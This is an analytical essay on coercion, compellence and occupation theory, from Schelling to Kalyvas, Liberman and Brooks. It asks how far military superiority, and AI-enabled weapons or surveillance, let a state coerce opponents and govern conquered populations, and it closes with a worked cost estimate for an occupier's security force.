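# Why defeating an opponent's defenses does not guarantee control: compellence, occupation and the effect of AI

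## Beating a defense, coercing an opponent and governing a population

In the spring of 2003 a US-led coalition invaded Iraq, defeated its army and took Baghdad in about three weeks. For years afterwards the coalition could not stop an insurgency or keep basic order in the country.

A side can defeat an army or control the country behind it, and it can do either one without the other. Most of the vocabulary strategists use for this difference goes back to *Arms and Influence* (1966), by the American economist Thomas Schelling. *Coercion Theory* (Tami Davis Biddle, 2020) traces the modern study of threats and violence to the same book. Schelling did his early work while arguments about nuclear strategy dominated the field, but his examples range from ancient Persia to the war in Algeria, and his ideas apply to any kind of force.

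### Taking something and being given it

In "The Diplomacy of Violence", the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling distinguishes "taking what you want" from "making someone give it to you". The first is brute force, which takes or destroys something without needing the opponent's consent and depends on relative strength. The second is coercion, which uses the threat of harm to shape an opponent's choice and so depends on what the opponent wants and fears. An army that storms a fortress is using brute force, while an army that shells the town below until the fortress's commander opens the gates is coercing him.

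Brute force succeeds when a side uses it, but a threat works best when the side making it never has to carry it out. Schelling treats hostages as the purest case of this because a kidnapper who kills the hostage has nothing left to trade.

The same act can be brute force or coercion, depending on its purpose. Schelling's example is the German offensive at Verdun in 1916. It was brute force if the Germans wanted to remove French infantry as a military obstacle, and coercion if they wanted to make the loss of sons and husbands so unbearable that France would welcome surrender. An attacker can have both motives, and Schelling doubts that the people who launch such campaigns always know which they are attempting.

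Schelling argues that brute force "can only accomplish what requires no collaboration". Force alone can kill, expel or disarm people and seize ground, but governing a conquered place also involves collecting taxes, keeping power stations running and getting witnesses to testify, all of which require cooperation. He gives the example of a policeman who could disable a man with a few blows but would rather make him walk to jail, so he applies a "come-along" hold, which hurts until the man walks.

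An exception is a side that wants only the land and is willing to kill or drive out everyone who lives there, because it does not need anyone's compliance. Schelling points out that in August 1945 the United States probably could have exterminated the population of Japan without nuclear weapons, given enough time and persistence. It had no reason to do so. Most conquerors want something from the surviving population, even if only an end to the fighting.

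### Deterrence, compellence, denial, punishment and assurance

Coercion takes two forms, deterrence and compellence. Deterrence is a threat meant to keep an opponent from acting, like the sign in Biddle's household example that warns burglars of an alarm system. Compellence is a threat, or limited harm, meant to make an opponent do something or stop doing it. In June 1945, for instance, President Truman told Charles de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it left the Aosta Valley in northern Italy, and the French complied.

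Schelling coined "compellence" in *The Art of Commitment*, the book's second chapter, after rejecting "coercion", "intimidation" and "compulsion", and called it "the best I can do." Deterrence, which aims to keep an opponent from acting, and compellence, which aims to make an opponent act, differ mainly in who has to move first. If one driver parks across a road, the next driver to come along decides whether to collide. It is harder to make the parked car move by threatening to ram it, because the threatening driver must go so fast that he can no longer stop. A deterrent threat can therefore stand indefinitely, but a compellent threat needs a deadline, and the coercer often has to start inflicting harm and continue until the opponent acts.

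Compellent demands are also vaguer than deterrent ones. "Stop where you are" is easy to understand, but "go back" leaves open how far, and "cooperate" has no natural end point. Schelling adds that trying to stop something already under way is much more like compellence than deterrence. His example is support for insurgents, where it is hard even to say what stopping would consist of. An occupier (a foreign power that rules a territory temporarily without claiming permanent sovereignty over it) makes this kind of demand on the people it governs.

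A coercer can make a threat effective through denial or punishment. Denial means convincing the opponent that its military plan will fail, as when a coastal state mines its beaches so thoroughly that an invader doesn't expect to get ashore. Punishment means hurting what the opponent values, as when the same state threatens to bomb the invader's refineries. *Beyond deterrence* (2023) notes that denial helps to hold off an attack once war has started and can also influence an attacker's calculations before then.

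Each of these threats needs an assurance, a promise that an opponent who complies will escape both the harm and further demands. "One more step and I shoot" deters only if the listener also believes that stopping will keep him alive. Under deterrence, the target tends to become more confident in the assurance as time passes without harm or new demands. Under compellence, the target has to take the promise largely on trust, because a state that moves back a mile has only the coercer's word that it won't be told to move back another. Doubt about that promise is one of the reasons weak states refuse strong ones.

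In Biddle's reading, the Gulf War of 1990–91 included most of these categories. The United States first sent troops to deter Iraq from moving into Saudi Arabia. In January 1991 it bombed targets in Iraq largely to compel a withdrawal from Kuwait, and it bombed targets in Kuwait mainly to weaken the Iraqi forces there. A ground army was also in place that could drive the Iraqis out by brute force if they would not leave, and it did so in February.

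Official doctrine does not always follow these distinctions. Biddle found that the foundational doctrine of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff divided the use of force into "annihilation" and "erosion", which only roughly match brute force and coercion. A revision that was still unpublished when she wrote used "compellence" to mean brute force, although Schelling treats compellence as a form of coercion.

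### Three things a stronger side can achieve

With these terms it is possible to pull apart three achievements that the word "victory" runs together.

Beating a defense means destroying an opponent's forces or getting past them, and brute force is enough to do it. Coercing an opponent means getting its leaders to give something up, sign something or stop something, which requires someone on the other side with the authority to agree. Governing a population means having control, defined here as the ability to get rules obeyed, collect taxes and suppress resistance in a territory day after day.

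A side can beat a defense, coerce an opponent or govern a population without doing the other two. The Jewish underground in Palestine in the late 1940s could not expel the British army, yet Schelling credits its terrorism with eventually influencing Britain's decision to leave. Germany's threat of force was enough to make Denmark submit in the Second World War with little physical damage. A state with nuclear weapons can devastate an enemy without first defeating its army.

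The problem of ruling people after breaking their defenses is very old. Schelling illustrates it with an episode from Xenophon, the Greek soldier and historian, who fought in Asia Minor under a Persian leader. The Persians had scattered the enemy's soldiers and occupied the land, but the inhabitants had gone up into the hills. The leader burned one set of villages and sent prisoners up to tell the inhabitants to come down, settle in their houses and submit, or lose their own villages and crops and starve. Schelling comments that military victory was "but the price of admission". The Persians wanted a settled and obedient population, and the victory had only put them in a position to demand one.

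A government's surrender does not guarantee control of its population either. Schelling notes that the same violence can mean different things at different levels of a society. During the first raids on London in 1940, the bombs were pure terror for the people under them, but for Churchill they were a source of inefficiency, because frightened people came late to work. A few casualties did not change his decisions. Likewise, when a cabinet signs an armistice, every village official, former soldier and shopkeeper must still decide whether to cooperate with the new ruler, who needs most of them to do so and to continue.

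Coercion is harder when the opponent must keep complying over time. Schelling observes that a single threat does not suffice in such cases, and that the coercer needs a pledge, a hostage or the ability to resume the pressure. British air commanders who bombed the villages of Arab tribesmen between the world wars demanded a fine and human hostages, partly so that they could enforce the settlement later without bombing again.

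Biddle draws the boundary between brute force and coercion slightly differently. In her account, a strong enough army can remove a government, install a friendlier one and "control the aftermath", all by brute force. That description fits the removal better than the aftermath, at least by Schelling's rule, because people who work, obey and report their neighbors are collaborating, however unwillingly. Her own list of the victor's responsibilities supports this objection. The victor must handle political settlement, postwar justice, security, and the care and feeding of the population until some new structure can take over. She calls this an immense task that can take years or decades, and adds that a beaten enemy may turn to irregular fighting to change the terms of its defeat.

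Nearly all the evidence about control is hard to interpret, since people in a quiet territory may accept the ruler or may only be afraid. Schelling thought that a well-behaved occupied country might be one where the occupier used the threat of violence so skillfully that it rarely had to punish anyone. A count of attacks in Hungary in 1950 would have given little warning of the 1956 rising in Budapest, which the Soviet Union crushed more than ten years after its army had won the war there.

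### What the offense-defense balance measures

Much writing about new weapons is about how they shift the offense-defense balance, meaning how easy it is to attack successfully compared with how easy it is to defend. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define this balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If a defender has spent $10 billion and an attacker would need $30 billion to get through, the ratio is 3. If a new kind of drone lets the attacker succeed with $12 billion, the ratio falls to 1.2, and attack has become much cheaper relative to defense.

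Formal models express the same idea with a contest success function, p = f(A, D), where p is the attacker's expected success, A is the attacker's investment and D is the defender's. Neither the ratio nor the function accounts for what happens after the attacker wins. The ratio in the example stays at 1.2 whether the inhabitants then pay their taxes or start bombing government offices. The measure is useful for comparing the costs of taking and defending ground. Cogan and Panda's *Revisiting the offense-defense balance* uses four indicators drawn from it (cost, territorial goals, optimality and force employment) to assess whether drones help Taiwan. It concludes that drones can strengthen Taiwan's defense if Taiwan can buy them cheaply, keep producing them and adapt its doctrine. Those indicators do not measure whether China could govern the island after a successful landing.

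Some definitions are broader. One measure that Van Evera (1998) proposes in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* is the probability that a determined aggressor could "conquer and subjugate" a state with comparable resources. He counts holding territory as part of offense and includes a country's social structure as a factor in the balance. Subjugating a state is closer to controlling it than breaking through its front line is. But his subject is why easy conquest makes war more likely, and much of his argument relies on the claim that states can use small conquests to make larger ones. That is plausible for a mountain pass or buffer territory, which benefits whoever holds it, but a factory or a province's tax revenue is valuable only if people keep working. So even with this broader definition, Van Evera assumes some of the control that the Iraq war put in doubt.

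### Where AI comes in

Some writers infer that a lead in artificial intelligence would bring lasting power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete world domination. The military part of the inference is easier to follow, because better AI could improve cyberattacks, drones and planning, and so break defenses. But to gain lasting power, whoever holds the lead must also change other governments' decisions or rule their people, and superior weapons alone do not accomplish either.

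AI might also help with coercion and governing. Coercion depends heavily on intelligence, because the coercer has to know what the target values, what it fears and how much it will endure. Governing depends on knowing who is resisting and having enough officials and police to act on that knowledge. Software that monitors a population and handles paperwork could make both easier. Conquerors might also need less collaboration if machines can do work that once required the conquered. Better information helps less with assurance, because a ruler's knowledge of its subjects gives them no reason to believe its promises. Whether AI-enabled surveillance and administration can narrow the gap between defeating an opponent and controlling it is an empirical question, and the several kinds of evidence on it vary widely in quality.

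### The kinds of evidence and their main weaknesses

Two terms recur in judging this evidence. A selection effect is a distortion that occurs because the observed cases are not a random sample. In a natural experiment, chance or an arbitrary rule decides who receives a treatment, so researchers can separate cause from coincidence.

| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets of military threats and bombing campaigns | How often coercion works across many cases | Selection effects: the easiest targets may give in before anyone makes a threat |
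| The war on Iran and the seizure of Venezuela's president, both in 2026 | How military superiority translates into compliance today | Only two cases, both very recent |
| Comparisons of occupations, such as Germany, Japan and Iraq | Which conditions accompany success | Few cases, which differ in many ways at once |
| Pacification scores and natural experiments from Vietnam | What bombing or a policy did to the places it touched | Strong on cause, but local, and dependent on wartime records |
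| Incident data on raids and the killing of leaders in Iraq and Afghanistan | Whether attacks rose or fell afterwards | Attacks are a poor stand-in for control, and soldiers compiled many of the records |
| Official inquiries into the fall of the Afghan Republic | How an administration failed from the inside | Hindsight, and officials with reputations to protect |
| Case reports of people deceiving surveillance systems | That a particular kind of evasion is possible | No indication of how often it works |
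| Statistical studies of surveillance inside authoritarian states | Whether monitoring goes with less unrest | Governments already in control may put cameras where they expect trouble |
| Reports from territories now occupied with digital surveillance | How the tools work against a hostile population | Restricted access, frightened witnesses and partisan sources |
| Arguments and simulations about more advanced AI | What would follow if the assumptions held | The assumptions do most of the work |

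## Theories of coercion: why a weaker side refuses a stronger one

In the autumn of 1939 the Soviet Union asked Finland for a naval base at Hankö, several islands in the Gulf of Finland and a new border on the Karelian isthmus, to better defend Leningrad against Germany. Finland, much the weaker country, refused, and the Red Army invaded on November 30. After more than three months of fighting Finland sued for peace and gave up more territory than Stalin had first demanded, but the war had killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers. Sechser, in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, treats this as a case in which each side held out for too much. Both would probably have done better with a deal in October. Theorists of coercion explain such failures in several ways, and they disagree about whether more military power makes a deal easier to reach.

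### The mechanics of compellence

A coercer that wants an opponent to act usually has to start hurting it first, so, as Schelling notes, the coercer needs a kind of harm that it can tolerate for as long as the pressure takes to work. A deterrent threat can be wildly out of proportion because nobody suffers the harm if the threat succeeds, but a compellent threat on that scale is hard to believe because the coercer can prove it only by carrying it out. The coercer must also be able to stop the harm when the opponent complies, or the opponent gains nothing by complying.

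Coercion can fail because the deadline is too short for the opponent to comply, or so long that the opponent doesn't need to. Schelling points out that a six-week bombing campaign can't enforce a demand that takes six months to satisfy. Pressure that goes on too long can also leave the opponent with nothing left to lose.

A weaker side may also refuse because giving in would embarrass it. China never had to admit that American threats kept it from seizing Quemoy, an island off its coast that the rival Nationalist government held, because not invading looks the same whatever the reason. But the Soviet Union could not hide that it was yielding when it removed its missiles from Cuba in 1962. Schelling thought the American bombing of North Vietnam gave the North a reason to cut its support for the Vietcong, the communist insurgents in the South, but also turned any cut into a public surrender.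 He therefore saw some merit in vague or private demands, which an opponent can meet without anyone noticing, though the opponent may then not know what would end the bombing.

A government may also be unable to comply with a demand. Schelling supposed that the United States did not know how much influence North Vietnam had over the Vietcong, and that North Vietnam might not have known either. Japan's surrender in 1945 depended on shifts of authority inside its government as well as on individuals changing their minds.

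The Cuban missile crisis is his example of compellence that worked. The demand was specific, the Soviets could meet it quickly, and the Americans could more or less check that they had. The naval blockade also left the next move to the Soviets, whose ships could still turn around.

### Why a deal should exist, and what destroys it

Schelling explains why a threat can fail, but he says less about why two governments that both expect heavy losses from a war don't settle. The political scientist James Fearon made that the central question of *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995).

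In his example, two states are bargaining over $100. Either can start a war, which costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each side, the average winnings of $50 minus the $20 cost. Both sides would do better with any of the many splits that give each more than $30.

Suppose state A would win a war against state B with probability p, and the war would cost them cA and cB, measured as shares of what the disputed thing is worth to each. A will accept any share above p − cA, and B will concede any share below p + cB. Fearon calls the gap between these two points the bargaining range. Its width is cA + cB, so a larger p moves the range in A's favor without closing it (though a very strong A may be able to claim everything). Weakness therefore gives a state a reason to accept a worse deal, but doesn't by itself explain why it would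 refuse every deal.

Fearon finds two convincing ways in which rational governments can still end up at war. One is that they have private information and a reason to lie about it. If two states are dividing $100 and each is sure of winning a war that would cost it $20, each values war at $80 and no split can satisfy both. Sharing what they know would correct the mistake, but each gains by exaggerating its strength or hiding its plans. In 1904 Russia's leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at about even if Japan attacked immediately. Russia refused to compromise because it believed that Japan would not dare to fight. Japan could not correct this belief, because the Russians would have had no reason to trust a boast and explaining how Japan planned to win would have spoiled the plan.

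The other is a promise that nobody can enforce. In a simplified version of Fearon's model, two states divide $100 every year for ten years. If they fight, the winner takes all the remaining money, but the war costs each side $50. Today either would win half the time, but from next year A would win nine times in ten. If B fights now, it can expect $450. If it waits, it can get at most $100 this year, and from next year A can hold it to a total of $40, which is all B could then expect from a war. A would promise B more to avoid a war today, but B knows that A will have no reason to keep the promise once it is stronger. On Fearon's account, a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an invasion.

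This applies to coercion when meeting the demand would make the coercer stronger. A state that gives up a border zone or a weapons program is less able to refuse the next demand.

Fearon's model treats each state as a single rational actor. He deliberately leaves out leaders who enjoy the benefits of a war while others suffer the losses, although he thinks such cases matter a great deal in practice. The model is more useful for identifying inadequate explanations of war, such as that both sides expected to gain, than for predicting which disputes will turn violent.

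### Goliath's Curse

Fearon remarks in passing that a small state may fight a losing war to earn a reputation for being hard to subjugate, and mentions Finland. In *Goliath's Curse*, Sechser (2010) builds a theory on that idea to explain why compellent threats often fail even though states usually aim them at much weaker opponents.

Suppose a target holds four assets worth 10 each, and a coercer demands one. If the target resists, it loses that asset and suffers 25 in war damage, but the coercer makes no further demands. If the target expects only one demand, it should concede, because it would lose 10 instead of 35. But if conceding would bring demands for the other three assets with probability q, the expected loss from conceding rises to 10 + 30q, which exceeds 35 when q is above about 0.83. Above that probability, the target should fight, even though it will lose the first asset anyway.

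A target threatened with enough harm always concedes, however little it trusts the coercer. The most it can lose by conceding is all four assets, worth 40 in total. If the war would do more than 30 in damage, the target would lose more than 40 by resisting.

A coercer that understood the target's position could also offer a side payment to get it to concede. At q = 0.9, the target loses 37 by conceding, so a side payment of 3 would be enough. Sechser argues that strong states tend to offer too little because their strength makes them more likely to underestimate how much conceding would damage the target's reputation.

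His later chapter adds uncertainty about the target. The coercer doesn't know whether it faces a "tough" target, which would suffer relatively little from war, or a "weak" one, which would suffer a lot. If a second dispute may follow, a weak target has a reason to refuse demands it would otherwise accept, because refusing makes it look tough and leads the coercer to demand less next time. With illustrative numbers, a weak target that would give up 70 percent of the prize in a one-off dispute might give up only 60 percent if a second might follow.

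In Sechser's model, greater military power can make a coercer's threats more likely to fail. Suppose war would cost the coercer 0.2 of the prize's value, a tough target 0.1 and a weak one 0.3. The coercer should then gamble on a large demand whenever it thinks the chance of facing a tough target is below 40 percent. If it becomes so much stronger that its own cost halves and the targets' costs double, it should gamble at anything up to 57 percent. The chance that its first threat fails rises from 8 percent to about 16 percent. The stronger coercer still does better on average, but it fails more often because its strength makes larger demands worth the risk. Sechser reports that the historical record of threats is consistent with this, although that record has problems of its own.

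There are two reasons to be careful with this theory. First, Sechser concedes that a winner-take-all war poorly describes a fight with a terrorist organization, and the same is surely true of many insurgencies. Second, fighting uses up soldiers and money. Treisman (2004) argues that this loss of resources often outweighs the gain in reputation, which makes giving in the sensible choice even for a determined state. In the example, suppose that resisting only lowers the probability of further demands from q to r. The target should then resist only if q − r is above 0.83. It therefore has to believe that fighting will greatly change the coercer's later behavior, and a small state that has just lost a war may well doubt that.

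### Why threats need believable promises

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, reach a similar conclusion without relying on reputation for toughness. They argue that a threat has to come with an assurance that the target won't be punished if it complies. Greater power makes the threat more believable but the assurance less so, because a state that can fight easily today can also fight easily next year. More power could therefore make coercion either more or less effective, and they don't claim to know where the turning point lies. Reid Pauly, a political scientist who works on the same problem, calls it the assurance dilemma.

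In their view, a target may refuse and fight because it expects to lose everything even if it concedes. The example above suggests that fighting for this reason makes sense only under fairly special conditions. A target certain to lose all four assets by conceding should accept 25 in war damage only if fighting gives it at least a 62.5 percent chance of saving all of them. Weak states rarely have odds like that in open battle, though they may in a long war of resistance.

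Iraq fits the broader argument that a weaker side may refuse demands because it doubts that complying will protect it. Its foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, complained in the 1990s that however much his government complied with UN weapons inspectors, it had no guarantee against another American attack. Libya fits less neatly because Muammar Gaddafi did comply. He gave up his nuclear program in 2003 after seeking assurances that the United States would not press for regime change, and in 2011 the United States intervened against him. Iran's distrust of American promises in 2026 follows the same pattern.

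Cebul and colleagues tested their theory in March 2018 with a survey of 1,028 Americans. Respondents read about an imaginary 2025 crisis in which China demanded that the United States recognize its claim to the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers. The researchers randomly varied whether China had military superiority in the region, and whether it had kept an earlier island agreement with Vietnam or made further demands. When China was stronger, respondents found its threats more believable and its promises less believable. They trusted its promises more when it had kept the earlier agreement, and they were more willing to accept its demand when they believed both the threat and the promise.

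Because the researchers assigned the versions at random, the experiment is good evidence that ordinary people reason this way when given the relevant facts, but much weaker evidence of how cabinets reason. The researchers expect officials to react in the same direction, since officials think further ahead than the public does. That is plausible, but officials also have secret intelligence and careers at stake, and the respondents did not face the real loss of an island.

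As a remedy, they propose a reputation for restraint, which a state earns by keeping its bargains and making no further demands on those who complied. They cite Bismarck, who took no territory from Austria after defeating it. Such a reputation may not survive a change of leader, and it takes time to build, so a newly dominant state has had little chance to earn one.

### The side with more at stake

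Andrew Mack offered another explanation in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (1975), with the Vietnam War in mind. Such a war is total for the weaker side, which is fighting for survival or independence. The stronger side is in no danger of invasion, so the war competes with its citizens' other concerns, and opposition at home grows as losses mount. The weaker side can therefore succeed without winning battles if it lasts until the stronger one decides that the war isn't worth continuing.

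Fearon's model can represent this because it compares the damage from war with the value of what is in dispute. Suppose the stronger side would win nine times in ten, and war would do 10 units of damage to each side. If the prize is worth 100 units to the stronger side, it will insist on at least 80 percent. If the prize is worth only 20, the same damage equals half the prize's value, so the stronger side will accept as little as 40 percent, even though its army is just as likely to win.

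Mack's argument is hard to test because nobody can directly observe how much a side cares. Analysts may be tempted to infer a side's determination from how long it held out, but that makes the theory impossible to disprove. There are also clear exceptions, such as Denmark, which submitted to Germany almost at once in 1940 even though its independence was at stake.

### What a better weapon changes

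In Schelling's terms, a weapon that the coercer can easily keep using for months solves the problem of keeping up the pressure. But it does not make the demand clearer, and a spectacular attack can make giving in more humiliating.

In the bargaining model, a better weapon should get its owner a better deal, but bargaining can fail in three ways. A secret weapon gives the opponent no reason to concede, a problem Japan had in 1904. A weapon that favors whoever strikes first can remove every stable bargain. If striking first raises the chance of victory from 50 to 75 percent in the $100 example, a surprise attack is worth $55 to either state, and they can't both get that much from $100. Fearon doubts that this often causes war by itself, because the European powers had lived at peace with the same technology before July 1914, but he thinks it makes other disputes harder to settle. Finally, a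 weapon that isn't ready yet can tempt a rival to attack before it is. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to AI and concludes that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war, mostly because nobody can enforce promises.

Better intelligence more clearly helps the coercer. In Sechser's simplest model, the coercer knows exactly how much the target will accept, so it never demands too much and its threats never fail. AI that helped a state understand its opponents might therefore aid coercion more than AI that improved its missiles.

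In the example with four assets, the target's response depends on the kind of weapon. One that raises the damage from 25 to 35 makes the target concede every time. A precise weapon that lowers the damage to 15 makes the target resist once q passes 0.5. A stronger arsenal can also make the target more afraid of the future. If it raises the damage from 25 to 28 but also raises q from 0.7 to 0.95, a target that would have conceded will now fight.

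A weapon that spares the stronger side's own soldiers weakens Mack's argument. In the case where the prize is worth only 20, cutting the cost of war from 10 to 2 raises the least that the stronger side will accept from 40 percent back to 80 percent. The stronger side is also willing to fight for longer because fewer of its soldiers die. Some scholars argue, however, that threats to use such weapons are weak, since a state that risks little by attacking reveals little about how far it would go. The weapon also doesn't change how much the weaker side has at stake.

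## Theories of control: what holding a population costs

When threats fail, the stronger side can still take the territory by force and try to govern its people. It then has to find its opponents among the population, and it needs people to arrest them and to guard roads, power stations and offices against those it hasn't found. Someone has to register inhabitants, collect taxes and run courts. The ruler must also keep its own police, soldiers and officials loyal. It suffers the damage that resistance does, and it loses output when people are unwilling to work properly.

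These six costs affect one another. In *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006), the political scientist Stathis Kalyvas quotes an Indian officer in Kashmir who thought very few militants were left there. When a journalist asked why the government still kept half a million men in the region, he replied that "you don't know who they are". A ruler that can't find its enemies has to guard nearly everything. Finding them is expensive too. In 1993 Britain's domestic intelligence service revealed that it spent 44 percent of its budget on the Irish Republican Army (IRA), which had around 600 fighters.

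### How rulers learn who is resisting

Kalyvas's theory is about wars in which fighters hide among civilians, and his cases include many foreign occupations. The ruler's basic difficulty is telling fighters from civilians, which he calls the identification problem. The CIA estimated that fewer than 1 percent of nearly two million small-unit operations in Vietnam between 1966 and 1968 made contact with the insurgents. Civilians often know who the fighters are, so the ruler depends heavily on their willingness to inform.

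Kalyvas sets aside people's loyalties because nobody can observe them in such a war, and behavior is a poor guide to them. A rice farmer in the Vietnamese village of Hiep Hoa might attend a communist rally at midnight and vote in a government election the next morning. The local communists would report that 90 percent of the villagers supported them, while the government's village chief would report that more than 95 percent had voted.

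Kalyvas argues that the more control a side has over a place, the more people there collaborate with it, whatever they thought before the war. He judges control by whether a side's troops and officials can move around safely day and night. People collaborate partly out of fear, but also because the side in control can protect them from its rival's revenge, provide schools or land, and look like the winner. In Nicaragua, the Sandinistas drew support from many mountain areas when they were rebels in the 1970s. Once they were the government and held the towns, many of the same areas supported the contra rebels against them.

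Kalyvas accepts that collaboration also produces control. His evidence for this step is mostly a large collection of examples, some of which have other explanations. Mountain farmers in Nicaragua, for instance, may simply have come to dislike the Sandinistas' policies.

Few rulers have enough troops to fully control every area. Where they don't, they use violence to deter people from helping the other side. Kalyvas argues that this works only if the violence is selective, meaning that it punishes individuals for what they did. In March 1944 the Germans in Greece announced that after any sabotage they would hang three residents of the nearest village, unless someone caught the saboteurs within 48 hours or the villagers proved that they had tried to discourage the sabotage. A villager who had done nothing could still be hanged under this rule. Suppose he has a 10 percent chance of dying in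 reprisals if he stays at home and an 8 percent chance of dying if he joins the partisans. He is then safer as a partisan, even if he doesn't care who wins. This is an example of Schelling's point about assurance, that a threat works only if people expect to be spared when they comply.

The argument assumes that there are partisans to join. In Kalyvas's model, the backlash grows with people's access to the rival side, so a ruler facing a weak or distant resistance can be much more brutal without provoking much backlash. The theory also covers only rulers who want to govern a population rather than expel or kill it. In a separate article, *The Paradox of Terrorism in Civil War*, Kalyvas explains that rulers use indiscriminate violence even where it backfires mainly because it takes far fewer resources than selective violence, and that most of them eventually switch to selective violence.

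Selective violence requires knowing who did what, and this information usually comes from neighbors. Informing is dangerous because the victim's family can retaliate by denouncing the informer to the other side. In Kalyvas's model, a person informs only if the satisfaction of getting rid of a local enemy is greater than the loss from dying multiplied by the probability of such retaliation. With his illustrative values of 33 for the satisfaction and 100 for the loss, people inform when that probability is below about one in three. The probability depends on how well the ruler can protect them. Data on tips from civilians in Iraq have since allowed researchers to study informing more closely.

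Kalyvas then divides a country at war into five zones, from full government control to full rebel control, and predicts where killing will occur. Under full government control, hardly anyone dares to help the rebels, so the government has little reason to kill. Where the government is dominant but still challenged, some people help the rebels and others feel safe enough to inform, so selective violence is common. Where the two sides are equal, many people help both but nobody dares to inform, and Kalyvas expects little violence against civilians. In the two zones where the rebels are stronger, people inform to the rebels instead, and any violence the government commits is likely to be indiscriminate. The government therefore gets the least help from informers where it most needs to win people over.

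Informers also lie. In 2003 the Colombian authorities arrested 74 people in one small town on one man's word, and many locals accused him of malice. Even so, Kalyvas argues that violence can deter without being accurate, as long as people believe someone is choosing the targets. The historian Peter Hart found that very few of the people the IRA killed between 1916 and 1923 were informers, yet British officials concluded in 1921 that its campaign against informers was highly effective. A surveillance system might deter people in the same way if they believed it worked, though obvious mistakes would weaken that belief.

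One simplification Kalyvas lists in his theory is that people expect the present level of control to last. This matters especially for an occupier, because an informer has to wonder who will protect him after it leaves. A British report from southern Greece in February 1949 described villagers who were surly and suspicious for the first few days after government troops arrived, but began to help with intelligence once they realized that the troops meant to stay.

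AI could affect control through what Kalyvas calls direct monitoring, in which the ruler watches people itself instead of relying on informers. He argues that this takes a large administrative apparatus, which a ruler cannot maintain in contested areas. Software might replace much of that apparatus, and rebels can't intimidate cameras as they can informers. But they can destroy the cameras or threaten the technicians who repair them, so even automated monitoring requires the ruler to have some control already.

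### Keeping the enforcers loyal

The people who watch, arrest and guard can turn against the ruler who pays them. Armed forces strong enough to protect a state are also strong enough to threaten it. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) argues that a strong external enemy reduces this problem, because officers who seized power would then have to defeat that enemy themselves. Paine, in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, points out that soldiers can also betray a ruler by doing nothing while a popular uprising or rebellion succeeds. For an occupier, this second danger is probably more common, because local police rarely have the strength to expel a foreign army but can easily ignore resistance to it.

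Guarding against coups can make popular unrest harder to handle, and vice versa. According to a book summary reproduced in the blog post *Dictatorships and the coercive dilemma*, preventing coups calls for fragmented forces recruited from a narrow group, while handling unrest calls for unified forces recruited widely.

An occupier can reduce the risk by using its own soldiers, but they are expensive and know little about the population. Local recruits know more, though few may believe in the cause. Kalyvas cites research based on court records about the Milice, the French militia that collaborated with Germany. Only about 5 percent of its members joined out of conviction, and between a quarter and a third joined to escape forced labor in Germany. People with such motives are useful while the occupier seems to be winning. In the occupied Soviet Union, between 10 and 20 percent of the partisans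 in 1944 were former collaborators with the Germans.

### Whether conquest pays

Many scholars assumed that a modern industrial country would always be a burden to its conqueror, who would have to suppress uprisings while workers went on strike, sabotaged machines and deliberately worked slowly. Liberman (1996) disputed this in *Does Conquest Pay?*, after studying the German occupations during both world wars, the Allied occupation of the Ruhr in the 1920s, Japan's empire and Soviet relations with Eastern Europe. He concluded that ruthless invaders can repress opposition and compel a defeated society to cooperate politically and economically. His claim covers only what happens once the conqueror is in charge, since he leaves out the cost of the war itself and the reactions of other states.

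Liberman also thought modernization helped the conqueror. People who don't farm can't feed themselves, so a ruler can make them choose between working and starving. He expected bar codes, miniature microphones, video cameras and computerized data banks to be more useful to the police than to dissidents.

Brooks (1999), in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, agrees that nationalism doesn't guarantee costly resistance but doubts that Liberman's cases are typical. Liberman looked only at places where a conqueror had enough control to start extracting wealth, which excludes countries such as Vietnam and Afghanistan, whose people fought too hard for an invader to get that far. This creates a selection effect, because the countries that are easiest to conquer may also be the easiest to exploit.

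Liberman and Brooks also disagree about the Soviet empire, Liberman's only case from after 1945. Brooks cites an estimate that the empire cost up to 3 percent of Soviet national product in 1980, nearly two-thirds of it in Eastern Europe. In 1988 the Soviet premier was shocked by a report that put subsidies to the East European allies at $17 billion a year. Liberman answers that those allies spent more on their own armies than they received in subsidies, which added to Soviet strength. Brooks doubts that Czechoslovak, Hungarian or Polish troops would have been loyal in a war.

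Brooks's main argument applies even if nobody resists. A supervisor can see whether a farm laborer or assembly worker is working, but can't easily tell whether an engineer is shirking or thinking about a hard problem. A conqueror of a knowledge economy would therefore have to monitor people more closely, and close oversight tends to reduce innovation. Investors would also hold back, because a conqueror can't credibly promise not to confiscate their money. Because companies now spread production across countries, the conqueror of a country that makes car transmissions would get a transmission factory without the rest of the car industry. Brooks admits that none of these arguments is decisive by itself, and they are deductions about conquests that haven't happened.

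Liberman has better evidence that rulers can suppress open resistance, but Brooks has the better argument about work that depends on initiative. AI surveillance helps rulers suppress resistance but is much less help in getting people to do that kind of work, since software can log everything an engineer types without showing whether she is stuck or stalling. If AI could do her work, however, the conqueror would need less from her.

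### A worked example

According to *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), AI greatly reduces the cost and labor of large-scale surveillance. The savings for an occupier depend on how much of its work is surveillance.

A disputed rule of thumb from past campaigns is that an occupier needs 20 security personnel per 1,000 inhabitants. For a territory of 30 million people, that means 600,000 personnel, who cost $60 billion a year at $100,000 each. If half of them watch and identify people, and software does 90 percent of that work, the force shrinks to 330,000 and costs $33 billion plus the price of the system. Even perfect software would save only another $3 billion, because the 300,000 personnel doing other work would still cost $30 billion. If only a fifth of the force watches and identifies people, software that does 90 percent of that work leaves 492,000 personnel, who cost $49.2 billion.

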